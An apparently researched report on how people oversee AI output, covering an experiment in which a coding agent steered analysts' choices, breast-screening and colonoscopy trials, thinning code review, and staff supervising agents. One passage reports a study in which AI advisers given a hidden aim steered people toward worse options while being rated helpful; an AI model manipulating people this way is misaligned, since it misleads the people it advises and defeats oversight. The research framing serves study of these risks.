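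The researchers think little was left to decide by then. Once an analyst had an estimate, the recommendation mostly depended on whether it passed the board's threshold. The agent may therefore have influenced the recommendation more through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was not part of the registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect, but it is consistent with how the recommendation depended on the estimate and the threshold.

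This is a problem for a firm that reviews work at the end of a job. A manager who questions only the recommendation may find that it follows from the estimate. The estimate itself depends on earlier choices, each of which is defensible.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained each decision without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their choices correctly, but 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

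These answers do not show that the analysts were hiding anything. The survey asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a person who finds an argument convincing can honestly give it as a reason without saying where it came from. Still, a manager who read only the explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed. Turner (2026) similarly concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

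The analysts' confidence was also a poor warning sign. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who had followed the agent on all four decisions rated their confidence in their conclusions at 71 on average, and those who had resisted at least once rated theirs at 73. Nobody suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's preferences.

Even before there were AI agents, people had trouble seeing what influenced them. The Transmitter also describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as the students', although the estate agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their own judgment.

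### Better work with the agent

Herdagdelen and colleagues recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom chose to work without AI. Reviewers graded all the analyses without knowing who had used Claude Code. The analysts who used it did better work than those who didn't.

| | Serious flaws in method or code | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 analysts with the agent | 3 (6%) | 65 minutes |
| 11 analysts without it | 6 (55%) | 90 minutes |

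The difference in flaws is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with so few participants. But the 11 chose to work alone, so the agent may not be the cause. They may have been less comfortable with modern coding tools, or differed in experience or in how seriously they took the task. To measure the agent's effect, the researchers would have had to randomly assign who could use it, as they did with its preferences.

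The agent probably did prevent some serious mistakes. A firm that removed it to protect its analysts' independence might get more independent judgments but also more broken analyses. It would do better to keep the agent and protect that independence another way, such as by having analysts write down their own view first.

### Is it a mistake to take good advice?

One reply to the study is that the analysts did nothing wrong. Both options were defensible, and the agent argued honestly for one of them. A good argument for one option gives a person with no preference a reason to choose it, and spending an hour on the alternative might be a waste. People take suggestions from capable colleagues in the same way.

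Herdagdelen and colleagues partly agree. Research on overreliance usually assumes there is a right answer, so people rely too much when they accept wrong advice and too little when they reject good advice. Neither description fits a choice between two reasonable measures of productivity. It is also unclear from the study whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it.

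The reply successfully defends the individual analyst, but does less to defend the analyst's signature as a safeguard. KIberblick points out that a review that only looks for errors will find nothing in such an analysis, because nothing in it is wrong. The board got what it wanted if it hired an expert to find coding mistakes, but if it wanted an independent opinion on how to judge the service, it got the result of a coin flip on most of the questions.

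Some of those questions were arguably not for the analyst to settle either. Whether to count yield per hectare or per unit of cost depends on what the cooperative wants from its farms. An analyst who noticed that the answer changed the recommendation could have shown the board both results. The accountant could do the same with the unsold stock, or phone the owner. When an agent argues well for one option, people are less likely to notice that there was a question to ask.

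Deference also makes agreement between experts less informative. Two analysts who separately choose between two options they find equally attractive will agree half the time. If both use agents that favor the same option, and each follows the agent 86% of the time, they will agree about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A manager who asks for a second opinion may take the agreement as confirmation, although it comes largely from the agents favoring the same option.

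Outside an experiment, nobody randomly assigns a preference to each user's agent, so agents based on the same model probably share preferences. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus among teams that use the same model, including teams that review AI safety.

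The defence also depends on the adviser being honest and competent, which people may be poor at judging. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, who gave some AI advisers the hidden aim of promoting a worse option. The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. These misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. The ratings show that people can find an adviser helpful while it leads them to a worse choice, though the participants were not professionals working in their own field.

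### How far the result carries

The 86% may not apply to ordinary work, mainly because Claude Code was told to take a side. Without that instruction, an agent might present both options or give way more easily when an analyst objects. The 91% figure shows that Claude Code has preferences of its own, but not how strongly it would argue for them.

The experiment also used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the cooperative, and just under a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. They had little reason to care whether the farms were judged by land or by cost. An accountant who has known the furniture maker for six years has better grounds for rejecting an agent's view of what the owner wants. The 38 cases in which analysts had already taken a side suggest that a stated preference alone is not enough, but those analysts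 had formed their preferences after only an hour's acquaintance with the client.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the data, so registering late weakens that protection. The delay matters little for the 72-point effect, which would be hard to produce by choosing a convenient test, but it matters more for the smaller effects, which were already uncertain.

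## Clinical trials and studies of AI with human readers

Breast screening is probably the best-measured hybrid workflow. Radiologists have used AI in screening hundreds of thousands of women, and researchers could wait to see which of them turned out to have cancer. The cooperative's analysts, by comparison, worked for about an hour on invented data.

### Two readers for every scan

Most organised screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. If either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The second reading takes a lot of time and finds few extra cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that put the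 number at 0.44 per 1,000 women. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

Even when two people read each mammogram, they miss some cancers. A cancer diagnosed between screenings is called an interval cancer. When researchers look back at the previous mammogram, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20% to 30% of these cases.

### How the Swedish trial sorted the scans

Lång and colleagues ran the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden to test whether AI could safely take over much of the second reading. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to ordinary double reading or to the AI group. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10.

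The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the system could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologist first read the scan without the marks. The researchers told the radiologists to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the AI had made an obvious mistake. A radiologist always made the final decision.

An early analysis shows where the AI group's cancers were.

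| Risk score | Women | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Transpara failed to score another 306 scans, which went to ordinary double reading. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. At that speed, finding one cancer takes about 100 hours of reading among the scans with the lowest scores and just over half an hour among those with the highest, even counting both readers' time.

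### More cancers from fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on all the women in the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that were found later.

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
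| False alarms (recalls minus cancers) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer at a 29% higher rate (95% interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial counted readings rather than hours, so the time saved could be more or less than 44%.

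The trial's main purpose was to check that using AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues can therefore rule out a large increase but can't conclude that AI prevents interval cancers.

Screening in the AI group found 76 more cancers, yet the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or not at all. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do, so treating them can do more harm than good. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of these, which is reassuring. But later rounds of screening are needed to show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding early.

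### Germany, where radiologists chose when to use AI

The German PRAIM study is much larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, and a scan was in the AI group if at least one of them used the AI software.

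The software tagged more than half of all scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their assessment 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal.

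Comparing the two groups is harder, because radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI software and could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read all the tagged scans with it and then switched to their usual software for the rest. One practical reason was that the AI software at first lacked a zoom function. As a result, the group of scans read without AI had a larger share of suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their planned analysis and adjust for which radiologists read each scan and whether it had a "normal" tag.

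| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The AI group found more cancers with or without the adjustment, but the conclusion that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on it. Eisemann and colleagues tested the method in several ways, including on a comparison where AI should have made no difference, and it passed, but it can't correct for factors nobody recorded. If radiologists also switched software whenever an untagged scan looked difficult, the study would understate the extra cancers found with AI and make AI's recall rate look too low. MASAI avoids this problem because a computer assigned the women to groups.

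### Why screening did better than most laboratory pairings

Part of the difference comes from what the studies compared. Most laboratory pairings failed to beat the better of the person and the AI, while the pairing in MASAI only had to match two radiologists, and the trial never tested the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that did test the AI alone. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. That suggests a small benefit from keeping the radiologist, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

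The Swedish radiologists in MASAI also spent their time differently from the people in most of the laboratory experiments, who decided every case with the AI's advice. MASAI kept two readers for the scans more likely to show cancer and used one for the rest. Cancers are therefore less rare in the high-risk group, which contains most of them. A radiologist in ordinary screening finds about one cancer in 200 scans, compared with one in 14 among scans that scored 10. Wolfe and colleagues found that rare targets are easier to miss, so readers may do better than usual on the high-risk group and worse on the low-risk group, which contains few cancers to miss.

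Lång and colleagues deliberately used automation bias. They expected a low score to make readers less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make them less likely to dismiss a real cancer. The order of work limited the bias. Swedish readers looked at each scan before they saw any marks, and German readers saw an alert only after reaching their own verdict. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists did not have this protection, and they counted the same X-ray evidence twice.

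Human readers can also have information that the AI lacks. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a workflow in which the AI flagged 1,345 scans for an extra human review, adding work instead of saving it. Senior readers dismissed more than half of these scans after looking at the women's earlier mammograms. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

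Screening programmes can find out fairly soon from a biopsy whether a recall was justified, and they later find many of the missed cases in cancer registers. The MASAI researchers could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen too far. Such checks are needed because an AI's scores can shift in a new setting. Researchers who tried Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites had to reset its thresholds, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

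Finally, the Swedish radiologists still had regular practice reading scans without AI. Twelve of the 16 read at least 5,000 scans a year. Before each session they rolled a die to decide whether to read scans from the AI group or the ordinary one, so they worked without AI in about half their sessions. A hospital that adopts the system permanently would have no reason to keep assigning sessions at random. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on AI once studies have shown it to be safe.

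No trial has tested these explanations separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

A study from Poland suggests what might happen when doctors get used to AI help in colonoscopies. The doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

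*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% after they began using AI for some of their patients, a fall of about a fifth.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some or all of the fall. The doctors may also have got into the habit of searching less carefully, rather than lost a skill, and a habit would probably be easier to reverse. An experiment by Troya and colleagues fits this explanation, because people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI was also looking for polyps.

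Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
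| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Even so, a hospital that keeps its AI could still have a problem on the day it fails, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues is more encouraging. It found no decline in performance on procedures done without AI after the technology was introduced, although the doctors' added experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

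For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with a fall in unaided detection from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. It is still unclear whether AI weakens doctors' unaided detection.

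### Letting the AI read some scans alone

In the early analysis of MASAI, radiologists would have done about 16,000 readings instead of 46,345 if nobody had read the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7. They would have missed six of the 244 cancers they found, but still found more than the 203 in the ordinary group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists in Germany had skipped every scan tagged as normal, they would have had 57% less to read and still found 16.7% more cancers than without AI.

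*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial with 31,301 women. The AI alone cleared the scans it rated low-risk, and two radiologists read the others with its help. Compared with ordinary double reading, this approach reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

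Using AI also increased recalls by 14.8%, which was above the limit the researchers had set. Recalled women need further tests, so the extra recalls use up some of the time saved on reading. The increase came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles, recalls stayed stable and the saving in reading time was similar.

Every woman in the Spanish trial also had an ordinary double reading, so none depended on the AI alone. This made the trial safer and let the researchers compare both methods on the same scans. But the trial did not test what happens when a programme stops having people read low-risk scans and nobody would notice if the AI started clearing the wrong ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* does not support autonomous reading yet, and notes that the randomised evidence for AI in screening comes from one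 trial in one country with one system.

England began a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists three randomised groups: one in which AI replaces the second reader, one in which AI sorts scans by risk, and one with ordinary double reading. At least one human expert will read every scan, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026).

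In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. If one person still reads every scan, AI can reduce the number of readings by only about half, however accurate it becomes, and MASAI has already reduced them by 44%.

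## Records of code and paper review as AI output grows

The screening trials fixed in advance how many people would read each scan. Software teams mostly decide for themselves how closely to check a change, and their tools record who read what and when. These records therefore show whether people keep checking when AI multiplies the work they have to check.

Developers usually propose a change to shared software by opening a pull request, which lists the lines they want to add, alter or remove. Colleagues read it, comment on particular lines and may ask for revisions. Once they approve it, someone merges the change into the program. When a team requires approval before merging, that step is called a review gate.

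A reviewer may know about other parts of the program that the author forgot or never saw. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists further purposes of code review, including spreading knowledge of the code and sharing ownership of it. One developer interviewed for the paper described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in how people viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging the fix.

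### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, so the results probably show what AI can do under good conditions rather than typical ones.

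Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers started using AI at different times, which let He and colleagues estimate its effect separately from other changes. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 25 after starting, while colleagues whose use of AI did not change go from 20 to 22. Under their method, staggered difference-in-differences, the estimated effect of AI is a rise of about 14% instead of 25%, because the developer would presumably have reached 22 anyway.

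By this method, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI. At the level of use typical in April 2026, output was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. The rest of the doubling occurred in early 2026 among both AI users and non-users. Better models or automated reviewers may have caused some of it, but the data can't separate their effects from those of other changes at the company.

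The developers were not randomly assigned adoption dates, and some may have decided to work harder in the month they adopted. Before adoption, their output followed a similar trend to their colleagues' output, which is reassuring. But two stricter versions of the method found a smaller average effect that could be due to chance.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that developers merely gamed the target, but they don't measure how useful the extra code was.

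### Where the extra reading went

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Within months of the order, more pull requests had an automated review than a human one.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
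| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so people still reviewed more of them than before. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the number with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say, but it is hard to believe that reviewers became twice as fast at careful reading.

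Waiting times suggest that careful review became a bottleneck. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first saved change to merging. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times for all pull requests recovered sooner because more of them received no such comment.

The company therefore merged more code than people had the attention to review carefully. If it had kept the share with a written human comment at 39%, and its staff had written no more of these reviews than they did, volume could have grown only about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

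Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those asked how reviewing had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said easier. Asked about reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said they now did this more often and 19% said less often. One interviewee said of rushed colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

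Most of the surveyed developers already used AI to help with reviews, and 78% of those asked thought it improved the quality of their reviews. But developers who used it were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. People with the most to review may be the most likely to use AI, so this doesn't show that the tools failed. Only about 9% of the developers invited to the survey answered, and those who felt overwhelmed may have been more likely to respond.

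### What a steady revert rate misses

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have risen if thinner review had let many more obvious faults into the company's software. He and colleagues also found that developers opened more bug fixes in the week or two after an AI-written change. But developers also opened more new features, and the difference between the two increases was well within what chance could produce.

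This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught many of the mistakes that people used to catch, or some of the lost human reviews may have caught few mistakes anyway.

But if pull requests triple and the share of reverts stays the same, the company has three times as many reverts to deal with. A revert also happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than repair it. If the fault is found six months later, when other code depends on the change, a developer will probably write a patch instead. Code that works but duplicates something elsewhere may never be reverted, although it makes later changes harder. He and colleagues had no records of incidents or of how easy the code was to maintain, and say they can't rule out problems of this kind.

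A revert rate also does not measure lost understanding. A team may not find out that nobody knows how part of its program works until it needs to change that part. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of developers said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. They were more evenly divided on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. The survey gives some reason to worry about understanding but does not establish a general decline.

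### From more code to slightly more software

A merged pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and reviewing code. They tracked this work through to releases, the numbered versions of a program that developers publish. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

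Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. The release figure excludes autonomous agents because the researchers could not estimate their effect on releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, so the gap between commits and releases is slightly smaller when both figures cover the same tools.

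The effect of interactive agents, which work alongside a developer, shrinks at every stage.

| Output per developer | Increase after 21 to 30 weeks |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, the human steps that AI has not sped up as much. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. With the fitted values, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. Demirer and colleagues treat the estimate as suggestive because it comes from the autocomplete results alone and assumes every stage works the same way.

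Review by a second person can explain only part of the pattern. Colleagues normally review a pull request after its author has opened it, but the gain had already shrunk from 109% for commits to 65% for pull requests opened. Before opening a pull request, developers may have spent time testing the agent's code or deciding whether it was worth proposing. That would still be a human bottleneck, but hiring more reviewers would not remove it.

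Some of the gap may come from what the researchers counted. Agents write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines but not the number of commits. The average number of lines per commit did not fall, so developers did not split their work into smaller commits. Releases are a coarser measure, because a team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as many improvements into each one without publishing more often.

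The effect on releases built up gradually, so more of the extra code may have reached users after the study ended. People may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project. Developers who started using Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, still made 23% more commits about half a year later. Some of the increase after developers adopted AI may therefore have come from new projects rather than the tool, though 23% is far below the 109% increase for interactive agents.

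A shortage of users could also hold software back. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were worse or people had no time to discover them. If the second explanation is right, users' attention is the main limit, and faster code review would mostly produce more apps that nobody uses.

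Something held output back in this study, unlike at the company that doubled its pull requests. But the two findings are compatible because He and colleagues did not measure releases, and the company may also have merged twice as many changes without giving its customers twice as much.

### Who reads what an agent writes

Independent researchers can use public GitHub projects to compare reviews of agents' work with reviews of people's. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents. They found no recorded review for 61% and a review by a person for only about 16%. The difference between how agents' and people's work is reviewed nearly disappears in projects that had both.

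| Pull requests in the same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| A review by a person | 30% | 31% |

The low overall figure therefore reflects which projects use agents more than how reviewers treat them. However, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. So some of what counts as human review of an agent is closer to supervising it.

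Review of agents' work also became more common in public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for people's pull requests stayed at about 14%. The median time before an agent's change was merged rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, and the median for people's changes rose from about five hours to eight. At He and colleagues' company, careful review also became slower, but the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell.

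How independent those reviews were depends on who counts as the author. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person involved in the review was the one who had asked the agent for the change. For 21.5% of people's pull requests, the author was the only person involved. The person who gave an agent its task is a second reader if the agent counts as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is a tool. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the same data therefore show either more independent review than before or much less. One reason to prefer the second interpretation, at least for matters of judgment, is that the analysts adopted their agent's choices 86% of the time.

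Reviews can also continue but become less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use, about the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight. For accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests, the rate fell below 30%.

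When people did review code, they wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Reviewers therefore probably wrote about as many comments as before, across nearly three times as much code. This could be because they had a fixed amount of attention to give, but wordier code or automated tools that catch small mistakes first would also reduce the number of human comments per line.

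Studies disagree about whether AI-written changes take longer to review. At the company with the doubling target, they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, agents' changes were merged faster than people's, but many were read only by the person operating the agent.

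Companies that sell to software teams report much larger effects. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites Faros AI's findings that median review time rose by 441.5% as teams adopted AI and that 31.3% more pull requests were merged with no review. Osmani warns that Faros sells into this market. The figures are a reason to look for longer review times and skipped reviews, but not good evidence of how large these effects are.

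Automated reviewers can read every change, but their review doesn't necessarily get a change accepted. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analysed 3,109 agent-related pull requests and found that 45% of those reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. People may have chosen to review the more promising changes. Many changes may also still have needed a person to take an interest before anything happened to them.

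### Limits on submissions

Open-source maintainers decide what goes into a public project, and anyone can send them a pull request. With AI, a stranger can produce one in minutes, but a maintainer still needs time to understand it. *The Final Bottleneck*, a blog post from February 2026, reports that the OpenClaw project had more than 2,500 open pull requests. In a queue that long, changes can go out of date before anyone reads them because the rest of the program has changed.

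Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests unless they come from people its maintainers trust. This saves the maintainers time, but it also turns away good changes from strangers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a milder response: projects generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility. Such rules shift some of the checking back to contributors, if they actually do it.

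In these projects, the shortage of attention limits output. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that found most rejections of agents' pull requests came from reviewers abandoning them, duplicated work, and failed builds or tests. Better agents could avoid the last two. An abandoned pull request may have been good, although reviewers presumably also abandon changes that look bad. The examples of OpenClaw and Pi don't show how many maintainers have this problem.

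Research papers can pose a similar problem. The preprint server arXiv publishes papers before, or without, journal review. Its moderators check whether a paper is suitable for the server, which takes much less work than judging whether its results are right. If AI lets people write papers faster, moderators have to choose, as maintainers do, between a longer queue, quicker checks and a limit on submissions. Even with a monthly limit per person, total submissions could rise if more people submitted a paper or two, or if co-authors took turns submitting. Submission counts alone would not show whether moderators were reading each paper less closely.

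## Records and interviews from people who supervise agents

Counts of pull requests show what people approved, but not how they divided their attention while agents worked. In Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) drew on employment records, logs of AI use, output figures, surveys, calendars, Slack messages, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

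Anthropic sells these agents, and outsiders can't recalculate its figures because it has published only aggregates. Its staff also have unusually good access to AI and feel strong pressure to use it. Their experience doesn't show how other firms work now, though it may show where those firms are heading.

### Six agent hours for every working hour

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, and 19 hours for every hour in the research organisation. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, explains the calculation. Wilmers and colleagues added up the time that agents and their subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job) spent generating text and using tools, leaving out any wait longer than 30 minutes. They calculated employees' hours by multiplying headcount by 40 hours a week.

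Six agent hours per working hour comes to 240 agent hours per employee over a 40-hour week. A week has 168 hours, so the average employee has the equivalent of more than one agent running day and night. The ratio would be lower if staff work longer hours, for example 4.8 at 50 hours a week.

An agent hour also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of human work. If five subagents each search a different folder for an hour, that counts as five agent hours, even if a person would have known which folder to open. The ratio measures how much activity there is to supervise, but it is a poor measure of how much of that activity is useful.

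### What the waiting means

Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This figure may overstate how much time was wasted, because elapsed time includes lunch breaks and nights unless the researchers cut out long gaps, as they did when they counted agent hours.

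Suppose an agent works for five 12-minute stretches in an afternoon, and the employee takes 8 minutes to reply after each of the first four. By the end of the fifth stretch, the agent has spent 35% of the session waiting. If the employee goes home and replies to the fifth message 15 hours later, the share rises to 94%, although neither the agent nor the employee has worked more slowly.

Even during the working day, an idle agent may cost the firm very little. Suppose an agent works for 15 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's time. By the fan-out formula, one person can keep four such agents going, and each spends 25% of its time on hold. If the person opens sixteen sessions instead, each agent's share of time on hold rises to 81% because it has to wait for fifteen others. Output stays the same because the person still answers one agent every 5 minutes.

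The 80% figure therefore fits the claim that attention is the binding constraint, because in this example extra agents add nothing. But it doesn't measure how much output the firm loses. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

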